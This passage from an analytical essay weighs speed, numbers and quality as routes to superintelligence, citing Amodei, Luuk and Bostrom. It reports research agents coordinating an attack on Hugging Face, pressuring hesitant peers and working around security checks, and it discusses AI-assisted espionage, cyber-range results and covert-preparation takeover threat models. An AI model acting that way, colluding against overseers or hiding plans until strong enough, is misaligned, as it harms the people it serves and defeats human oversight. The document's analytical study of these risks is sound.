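Adding agents stopped helping beyond a small number. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. Token use doesn't show whether larger teams built better applications.

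Neither result carries over directly to a group of 1,200 agents. Kim and colleagues divided one small budget among the members, so each added agent left the others with less room to think. At Hugging Face, every agent had its own token budget, often in the millions, and sent only about 60 messages and files over five days, so communication took up much less of its capacity. Karnofsky's copies would also add to the total amount of thinking. The results are still relevant to them because the kind of task matters. Earning money or searching for security holes divides easily among many copies, but working out a single plan may not.

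### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues measure how errors spread in two ways, with very different results. The first uses token records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It gives a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with a single agent. The second counts finished tasks, and by that measure teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of the time, against 53% for a single agent. The first factor also had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers.

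Checking members' work seems to matter, though. Independent teams passed their members' mistakes into the final answer. In centralised and decentralised teams, a coordinator or the other members could catch some of these mistakes, and factual errors fell by about 23% on average in the kinds of team that checked.

Something similar happened on the message board. One agent wrongly predicted when the agents' machines would next restart, and others soon refuted it because they could all see the restarts. But no agent could see its own score, so the belief in a strict scorer lasted for days and drove the board's largest projects. Nearly all of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they relied on the same paper, so a thousand more copies would have added little independent judgement. A better mind might have looked for a way to test the belief before building on it.

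### Measured against Bostrom's bar

The Hugging Face group was far from a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It worked on one kind of problem for five days and did not achieve its aim. It is unknown whether the group hacked better than a good human team of the same size, and even if it did, it would have been superior in only one field.

The group was also tiny compared with the one in Karnofsky's scenario, which has 250,000 copies for every agent in the attack. If the research model needed about as much computing power as Kimi K2.6, a few hundred chips could have run all 1,200 agents. The attack didn't require an exceptionally large model either, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The group's organisation is more relevant to Bostrom's definition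 than its results, because he allows a collective to improve by organising itself better. In under five days, the agents went from a single plea for help to using mailboxes, coordinators and signed orders.

### Would copies cooperate?

The incident is fairly strong evidence for Karnofsky's assumption. Nobody told the agents to help each other in this test, though one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Over 90% of the 533 longer-standing members of the board joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the investigators describe only one that refused altogether. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access, and the group obeyed. The investigators found three to six agents in about 1,300 transcripts that considered alerting a human, but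 none did.

However, most of them had little to lose by cooperating. They had the same kind of task, and a way round the scorer would have helped them all. Many of the volunteers for risky experiments thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. When one of them hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, partly because it judged the risk to its task too high. Copies with different employers and tasks would have less reason to make such sacrifices, though they might trade favours, as a few agents on the board did.

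The incident is much weaker evidence that copies could keep a shared plan secret, because these agents hid very little from people. They often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but rarely how to avoid human attention. They could be this careless because OpenAI was slow to notice what they were doing. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI detected the July activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

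## Cyber operations, where thinking speed counts

Large numbers probably helped the Hugging Face agents break in sooner. But a computer network is also one of the few places where a mind that thinks much faster than people could use nearly all of its speed, because servers usually answer within a fraction of a second. An agent attacking a network repeatedly reads the last reply, thinks, sends a command and waits. If the wait lasts only milliseconds, the agent spends almost all of its time thinking.

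The table compares a copy that writes 35 tokens per second with one that writes 1,000, about 29 times as fast. It assumes each step takes 500 tokens of thought.

| What the agent waits for | Wait | Step at 35 tokens per second | Step at 1,000 tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server's reply | 0.05 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 26× |
| A program that runs for half a minute | 30 seconds | 44.3 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 1.5× |
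| A person's approval | 10 minutes | 614 seconds | 600.5 seconds | 1.02× |

Real operations involve all three kinds of waiting, and by the bottleneck formula, a few long waits can cancel most of the gain from faster thinking.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

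Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking in, or deciding which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the human role at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

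Even these short reviews would limit a faster attacker. If Claude had thought a hundred times faster, four hours of work and ten minutes of review would have taken about 12 minutes in total, which is only about 20 times faster. Most of those 12 minutes would have been review, and this assumes that the operator was at the keyboard when Claude finished.

Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At two a second, 5,000 requests would take about 40 minutes rather than a few seconds. Anthropic says human hackers could not have matched even the corrected pace, but that pace is weak evidence of how fast Claude was thinking. If the requests were calls to Claude, several a second would mean that many copies were running at once. If they were commands to the targets, the scanning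 programs that human hackers use can send them just as quickly. Claude's advantage in this campaign seems to have come more from numbers than from speed, because it worked on several targets in parallel and kept separate records for each.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its claims. A faster model with the same error rate would have given them more to check per hour.

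Outsiders could check very little of this account. The report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruder, and several security researchers complained about this when it appeared. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence. The figure of 80 to 90% is based on the volume and tempo of requests and on patterns of activity. It probably overstates the AI's share of the work, because software makes far more requests than a person to reach the same result. Anthropic could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude, so any work the operators did elsewhere, such as building the system that directed the agents, may be missing. The report is good evidence that Claude carried out long stretches of real intrusions, but weak evidence of how much skilled human work it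 replaced.

### A network that takes an expert 20 hours

Tests on simulated networks are easier to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are small company networks built for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from a first survey to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

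AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

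With so few attempts, a rise from 3 to 6 or more would happen by chance about one time in five if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably was more skilled.

Skill has also been growing quickly on AISI's shorter tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At that success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the month it detected GTG-1002, could complete only tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This may help explain why the group's operators needed to check so much.

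AISI measured progress on The Last Ones in tokens, which gives a rough test of whether speed could replace skill, since a larger token budget allows more thinking, just as a faster mind can think more in the same time. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, but extra tokens did much less for GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Either way, it resembles Vinge's sped-up dog, which might never reach a human insight however long it thought.

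Repeated attempts can make up for limited skill once a model succeeds some of the time. If each attempt has a 30% chance, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though neither completed the range. But on a real network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

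### Would the attacks have worked at human pace?

Mythos Preview could almost certainly have thought at human speed on The Last Ones and finished the same steps a few days later, because nobody is watching the network and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

A harder range gives more direct evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described this range as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table combines success counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with timings from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

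| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as its successor and succeeded just as reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. What separated success from failure was therefore skill. (The test made success easier in some ways: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than it had intended.)

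Even the difference in time between the two Astra models may reflect skill. The newer model's runs took less time and cost less, by about the same factor. If it had only written tokens faster, each run would have used as many tokens and cost about as much, or more. It seems to have needed less work to reach the goal, unless its price per token was also much lower.

The espionage campaign would probably have worked at human speed too, at least against the few organisations it breached, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. But human hackers would have needed several teams to work on 30 organisations at once.

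### How fast models think

Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought is 380 words a minute, which is about 507 tokens a minute, or 8.4 per second. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second is about 120 times as fast, and one that writes 35 is about 4 times as fast. The conversion is rough, since people do much of their thinking without words.

Language models write one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled how fast Nvidia's H100 chips can do this. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. One H100 would need about 42 milliseconds to read it (ignoring that the model doesn't fit on one chip), which allows 24 tokens per second, or about three times human speed.

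Splitting the model among several chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their results four times in each of the model's layers, and this takes longer the more chips there are. In the simplest version of Erdil's model:

time per token = 4 × L × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + M / (n × B)

Here L is the number of layers, n the number of chips, M the size of the model in bytes and B the speed at which one chip reads its memory. The 2 µs (two millionths of a second) comes from the delay when neighbouring chips exchange data. As n grows, the reading time falls but the time for combining results rises, so speed peaks at a certain number of chips. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, the peak is 234 tokens per second, reached with 26 chips. With 100 chips the speed would fall to about 160 tokens per second, so an operator could not keep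 raising it by buying more chips.

Larger models are slower. The table gives Erdil's top speeds for five models and converts them at 8.4 tokens per second. (The figure for GPT-4 relies on an outside report of its design.)

| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | Chips needed | Multiple of human thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 | 11 | 114 |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-3 | 148 | 42 | 18 |
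| PaLM-540B | 86 | 79 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 173 | 7 |

As a rule of thumb, the time a model takes per token grows with the square root of its parameter count, so a model four times as large writes about half as fast. To the extent that a better mind needs a larger model, it will also be slower on the same chips.

These limits can change. Many operators use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check all the guesses in one step. Epoch AI found that this can triple the speed at which a batch of requests produces text. It also estimated from hardware tests that each step has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which allows at most 200 steps per second. At three tokens per step, that would be 600 tokens per second, or about 70 times the speed of human thought.

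### What speed costs

Speed is expensive because it leaves chips underused. Reading the model's parameters once can serve many users, so operators normally process hundreds of requests together. But the chips must also exchange partial results for every request, so processing more requests together takes longer. Generating text faster therefore means processing fewer requests at once, which leaves fewer to share the cost of each reading. Without this communication between chips, top speed would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting. Erdil considers that figure unrealistic and expects real costs to vary much more.

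AI companies were already charging for speed in 2026. In February Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. For the same money, a customer could run six copies at normal speed. The same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it said could write over 1,000 tokens per second on specialised Cerebras chips. This was a smaller version of OpenAI's main coding model, as Erdil's rule would suggest.

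Tokens per second also overstate how much faster than a person a model finishes a task. A person thinks at roughly 30,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 typically needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. The table corrects for this, assuming that one copy writes all the tokens in sequence.

| Tokens per second | Multiple of human thought | Speed on the task at 100,000 tokens per human hour | Speed on the task at 1 million tokens per human hour |
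|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 150 | 18 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 3.6 |

Total token counts are even less useful for judging speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 per second. One copy of such a large model is unlikely to have written that fast. Agents usually reread the record of their work before each step, so the model probably read most of these tokens.

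### When the defenders think as fast

Speed matters most against an opponent who reacts, and AISI's ranges have no such opponent. Zero Energy ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Mathur reports that AISI warned a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" such a team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. The research organisation RAND has called for tests with active defenders.

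An attacker needs skill to evade a security team, but it can also succeed by working fast enough to finish before the team shuts it out. Suppose a team needs 24 hours from the start of an attack to notice the intruder and shut it out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish in time and GPT-6 Astra's would not, although both models can solve the range. A team that needed only four hours would stop even the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

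Giving the defenders equally fast AI would not restore the old balance by itself, because defenders often have to wait for people. An attack might take ten hours of thinking, while the defence takes two hours of thinking and six hours of waiting for approvals. At human speed, the defenders finish two hours before the attacker. If both sides think ten times faster, the attacker needs one hour and the defenders need 6.2. The defenders could win again by approving certain responses in advance, such as letting software cut off a suspicious machine at once, but the software would sometimes cut off machines that staff or customers need.

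The incidents so far suggest that such waits are long. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse GTG-1002's activity, but they took ten days to map the campaign while they notified victims and worked with the authorities. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet. Having fewer openings would help against an attacker of any speed, though the Astra models found a way through a network in which AISI had planted no openings.

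Defenders also need good judgement. OpenAI's staff let the suspicious ExploitGym run of June 2026 continue, and faster thinking would only have led them to the same wrong decision sooner.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden may have reason to go slowly. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The same work spread over several months might have been harder to spot. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario, which have to stay unnoticed until they have a safe base, would have to choose between speed and stealth each time they broke into a server.

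## Amodei's "country of geniuses" and the pace of physical experiments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given one of the few descriptions of advanced AI that specify how clever, how numerous and how fast the AIs would be. He also allows for the delays of physical experiments. A server answers within milliseconds, but a cell culture can take days to grow and a drug trial can take years. He set out the description in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what could go well, and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is about what could go wrong.

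Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots remotely. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can pursue separate tasks or work together, perhaps with some groups trained as specialists. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

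Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, but the quality it requires is fairly modest by Bostrom's standard. A mind somewhat better than the best human in every field would surpass us by much less than we surpass other animals.

### How much speed, and how many chips?

Amodei's figures for speed vary. His definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed. When he later asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, he writes that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, but also that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. He based the original range on 2024 models, which he says could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 500 words, that writing speed is about 33 tokens per second, or about four times the speed of human thought by Epoch's conversion.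 His multiples are higher because they compare the models with people who are reading and typing.

A copy that did ten hours of human work in an hour would have to generate 280 to 2,800 tokens per second, if it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks. Fifty million copies would have to generate 14 to 140 billion tokens per second. That is 2 to 23 times what the Blackwell chips in service at the end of 2025 could generate with inputs of the length typical for coding agents, assuming that a genius takes no more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6. At Epoch's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, capacity would reach that level within one to three years.

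The speed of each copy looks like the harder requirement to meet, since even 600 tokens per second is optimistic for a large model on ordinary chips. But 500 million copies at human speed would do the same amount of thinking, so most of Amodei's scenario would still hold without faster copies.

### Which form each risk uses

Amodei lists five risks that the country would pose. They use quite different parts of his definition.

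| Risk | What happens | Form it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The AIs turn against humans and take over by weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing | Numbers, with quality for new weapons |
| Misuse for destruction | An AI guides an unskilled attacker through a process lasting weeks or months | Expert human quality, available to many people |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for drones, surveillance, propaganda and strategy | Numbers, with quality for strategy |
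| Economic disruption | AI replaces workers across most jobs and concentrates wealth | Numbers, at adequate quality |
| Indirect effects | A century of progress arrives in a decade and destabilises society | Quality and numbers, plus fast experiments |

Misuse for destruction needs the least. The AI only has to match a trained specialist, and thinking faster would hardly help, because the attacker still has to do the work by hand. The danger in Amodei's account is that most people who could cause mass death today have careers and a lot to lose, while a cheap expert adviser would also serve people who don't. (He does add a further worry about AIs far more capable than today's discovering new kinds of dangerous organism, which would take superhuman quality or a great deal of research.)

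The autonomy risk Amodei describes is close to Karnofsky's scenario. He imagines the geniuses dividing their efforts among software, hacking, physical research, relationship building and statecraft, and thinks they would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over if they chose to. They wouldn't need bodies, since they could control existing robots or pay people. He adds that rival AIs might not keep each other in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may therefore go wrong in similar ways.

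Most of the tools for seizing power also depend on having many AIs. Reading every message in a country takes a huge number of competent readers, and steering a million drones takes a million adequate pilots. The quality of each AI matters more for a "virtual Bismarck", Amodei's term for an AI that advises a government on strategy, and for defeating nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding hidden submarines. New sensors or weapons would also need physical research, which is subject to the limits he describes on the power of the "country of geniuses".

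### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei rejects the idea that the geniuses would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better minds would add very little. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots, and in the same way he asks what would run short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five things:

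- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and chemical reactions take the time they take.
- **Data.** Biology has plenty of measurements but few that isolate one cause from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials, for example, involve rules and paperwork beyond the time the science takes.
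- **Physical laws.** These are absolute.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of the other limits over time. It might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help redesign the clinical trial system. He thinks the same limits apply to AI that improves itself, so he expects models to keep getting smarter but with less and less effect on the rest of science.

### Why tenfold, and why not a hundredfold

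Amodei, who has worked in biology, believes that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's evidence is historical. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Other discoveries began as cheap side projects. This suggests that better minds would find more, but hindsight makes discovery look easier than it was, because people forget the equally promising side projects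 that failed.

Faster thinking alone could not produce a tenfold gain. By the bottleneck formula, waiting would have to take up no more than a tenth of the total time, and animal experiments alone can take months. Amodei's gain therefore has to come mostly from choosing better experiments and running many at once. He thinks many can run at once because most of the major discoveries don't depend on each other.

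Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be roughly a hundredfold acceleration, but a single year leaves less time for experiments that must follow one another. Suppose a treatment needs four experiments in a row, each lasting six months. With enough laboratories, the geniuses could develop a thousand such treatments in two years, but none in the first year.

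### Luuk's model of choosing what to test

Hendrik Luuk, a machine-learning researcher at the drug company Pfizer, expressed the same intuition as a formula. Luuk's preprint, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as skill in picking hypotheses that will pass their tests, given the same starting knowledge and computing budget. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test still takes just as long.

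An agent with skill b picks the best available hypothesis with probability b, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would succeed, a random pick succeeds with probability r. The agent's chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r, and the gain from replacing an agent of skill b2 with one of skill b1 is:

gain = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

If r = 0.1, one hypothesis in ten is worth testing. An ordinary agent with b = 0.1 succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of its tests and needs about 5.3 tests per success. A superintelligent agent with b = 0.9 succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of its tests and needs about 1.1 per success. It therefore gets 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times as many successes per test.

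If half of all hypotheses were good, the gain would be only 1.7, because a random pick would often work. If one in a hundred were good, it would be 8.3. However hard the problem is, the gain cannot exceed 9, the ratio of the two skills (0.9/0.1).

That ceiling depends on how good human scientists already are at choosing, which the preprint does not measure. Luuk assumes a skill of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. An agent with a skill of 0.009, which Luuk calls "naive", would have a ceiling of 100.

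### Nine tests or ninety

Luuk then ran simulations in which an agent tests hypotheses one at a time until nothing useful is left. There are 100 real hypotheses, some of which become available only after others succeed, and in most settings there are more duds than real hypotheses. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two of the settings, ten key steps also need authorisation, so they take 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives average times over 100 runs.

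| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Gain, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
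| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even a perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. This gap of about 96 times mostly follows from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The number of tests is more informative. The perfect chooser needs about nine in either setting, and the ordinary agent about 90. If each physical test took a month, the ordinary agent would need a little over seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months.

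Luuk calls this ninefold gain "an explosion in slow motion" and uses it to argue against takeoff within days or weeks. Amodei presents almost the same gain, tenfold, as radical. They differ mainly because Amodei compares the gain with the normal pace of science, while Luuk compares it with a takeoff in days or weeks.

The first two rows of the table show why a large gain doesn't have to mean rapid progress. Adding duds raises the gain from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent now wastes most of its time, but the superintelligent agent still takes 12 or 13 units. For a takeover, the number of months humans have to respond matters more than the gain. As Luuk acknowledges, only the digital setting without delays offers both a large gain and a short wait, and hacking is the obvious example.

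### What authorisation delays do

In the digital setting, the delays cut the gain from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that the delays hold back a superintelligent agent disproportionately. This is true in ratio terms, since they make it nearly five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower.

In units of time, however, the delays slow the ordinary agent more, by 56 units against 41 for the superintelligent agent. The superintelligent agent's lead grows from about 80 units to about 95. So delays that apply to everyone would not help human competitors catch up, but they would give overseers about 52 units to notice a problem instead of 10.

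This also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the authorisation, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in with credentials they had found. Luuk proposes dividing authority, so that deceiving one person or stealing one password is not enough, and requiring physical keys for the most dangerous actions. The preprint calls this putting "physics in the loop".

### Fewer, cheaper and simultaneous tests

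Luuk describes the assumption that each test takes a fixed amount of time as the model's "strongest structural commitment". Luuk defends it by arguing that a faster method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to develop and check against known results. But Luuk concedes that better instruments could then make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out.

Whether a faster method is worth developing depends on how many tests will use it. Suppose a better method takes six months to develop and shortens each test from a month to a week. An agent that needs ten tests would finish in a little over eight months instead of ten, which hardly justifies the effort. An agent that needs 100 tests would finish in about 29 months instead of 100. A country of geniuses working on thousands of related projects could share one method among all of them, so in this case having more agents makes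 higher-quality intelligence more valuable. This fits Amodei's view that new tools drive most of biology's progress.

A model can also replace some tests. Amodei's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which he regards as a proof of principle in a narrow field. More effective drugs can also have shorter trials. He points out that trials are often large and slow because they must measure small benefits, such as a few extra months of survival. Regulators approved Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

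Each of Luuk's simulated tests gives a yes or no answer about one hypothesis. The preprint argues that richer experiments would reduce the number of tests by only a constant factor, which the ceiling on the gain already covers. This does not follow, because the ceiling compares agents that both test one hypothesis at a time. If one of 128 samples is contaminated, checking them one by one takes about 64 tests on average. An agent could instead mix material from half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the bad one, and keep halving the suspect group until it finds the sample, which takes seven tests. This requires no skill at guessing which sample is bad.

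Running more tests in parallel is another way around the limit. The ordinary agent in the worked example succeeds on 19% of its tests. If it ran ten different tests at once, it would have about an 88% chance of at least one success, nearly the same as the superintelligent agent's 91% on a single test. Ten times as many laboratory benches would therefore make up for most of the difference in quality, at least for one step.

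Luuk replies that parallel experiments raise output without shortening the decisive test, and that running them at scale takes money and permissions that governments can restrict. The first point holds for the nine or so tests that succeed, to the extent that each depends on the one before. But nearly 80 of the ordinary agent's 88 tests in the physical setting are failures, and those could be run in parallel.

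Thinking speed helps least here, and the simulation leaves it out by counting only the time tests take. A copy running at 100 times human speed would experience a week-long experiment as nearly two years of waiting. It could spend that time reanalysing old data or supervising other experiments, but then it would benefit from having many benches, as a group would. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a fictional room that gives a person extra time to think, and finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because the bottleneck formula limits how much the extra time can help science. Gwern still expects an AI to make good use of extra speed, because it would avoid most of the drawbacks a person in the room would face.

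### What laboratory robots could change

Amodei's geniuses would run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by directing human staff, as a professor does with graduate students. Luuk lists automated laboratories among the objections to the preprint's argument, but replies only that restricting an AI's access would still work, and doesn't estimate how much time such laboratories save.

The time saved depends on what the delay consists of. Suppose a weekly cycle includes four days of cell growth and three days of preparation, queues and analysis. If robots and fast AI analysis cut the three days to half a day, the cycle still takes four and a half days because the cells grow no faster, and the laboratory works about 1.6 times as fast. Robots can also fill hundreds of small wells in one go and work through the night, which allows many more tests per cycle.

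Robots would therefore help more with running many experiments at once than with speeding up a series in which each experiment depends on the last. They would be more useful to an AI workforce with many ideas to test than to a single brilliant AI that already knew which nine tests it needed. They would also leave a physical trail, since someone has to supply the chemicals, cells and spare parts.

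### Takeovers that need no new science

Luuk's limit applies only to plans that depend on new physical technology. The preprint also describes a catastrophe in which the dangerous machinery already exists and the AI only has to get past whoever controls it, and another that is entirely digital. Amodei's autonomy risk could take either route, because hacking, persuasion and control of existing robots need no new discoveries in physics or biology. If his geniuses wanted superior weapons, both his estimate and Luuk's suggest months or years of work, unless the weapons needed very few tests.

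An AI might try to skip the tests. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that even brilliant reasoning becomes knowledge only once an experiment confirms it, and cites the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But an AI that wants a working device could build on a theory it considers 80% likely to be true, without meeting a physicist's standard of proof. If the design depended on ten such theories, though, and each was independently 80% likely, all ten would be right only about one time in nine.

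## Yudkowsky and Soares: takeover by technology humans could not foresee

Amodei and Luuk expect experiments to slow the development of new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments and would win with inventions that nobody had thought to guard against. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes the kind of takeover that seems to depend most on a better mind. Before the book, Bostrom had described the general course of such a takeover, and Yudkowsky had suggested a technology for it.

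### Preparing in secret, then acting openly

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. Researchers first build an AI that can help improve AI. It then becomes better at this than they are, improves itself quickly and gains other abilities. In the third phase, it prepares covertly, making a long-term plan and hiding it, perhaps by pretending to be cooperative. Once it is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters, it acts openly and nobody can stop it, a position Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of sudden takeover with one in which people gradually hand control to AI systems.

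Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence could use: intelligence amplification (improving itself), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Not all of them require a better mind. Millions of competent workers would make an AI extremely productive, and hacking depends on skill that AISI can measure in hours of expert work. Strategy, manipulation and technology research are where a better mind is more likely to do what a larger workforce could not.

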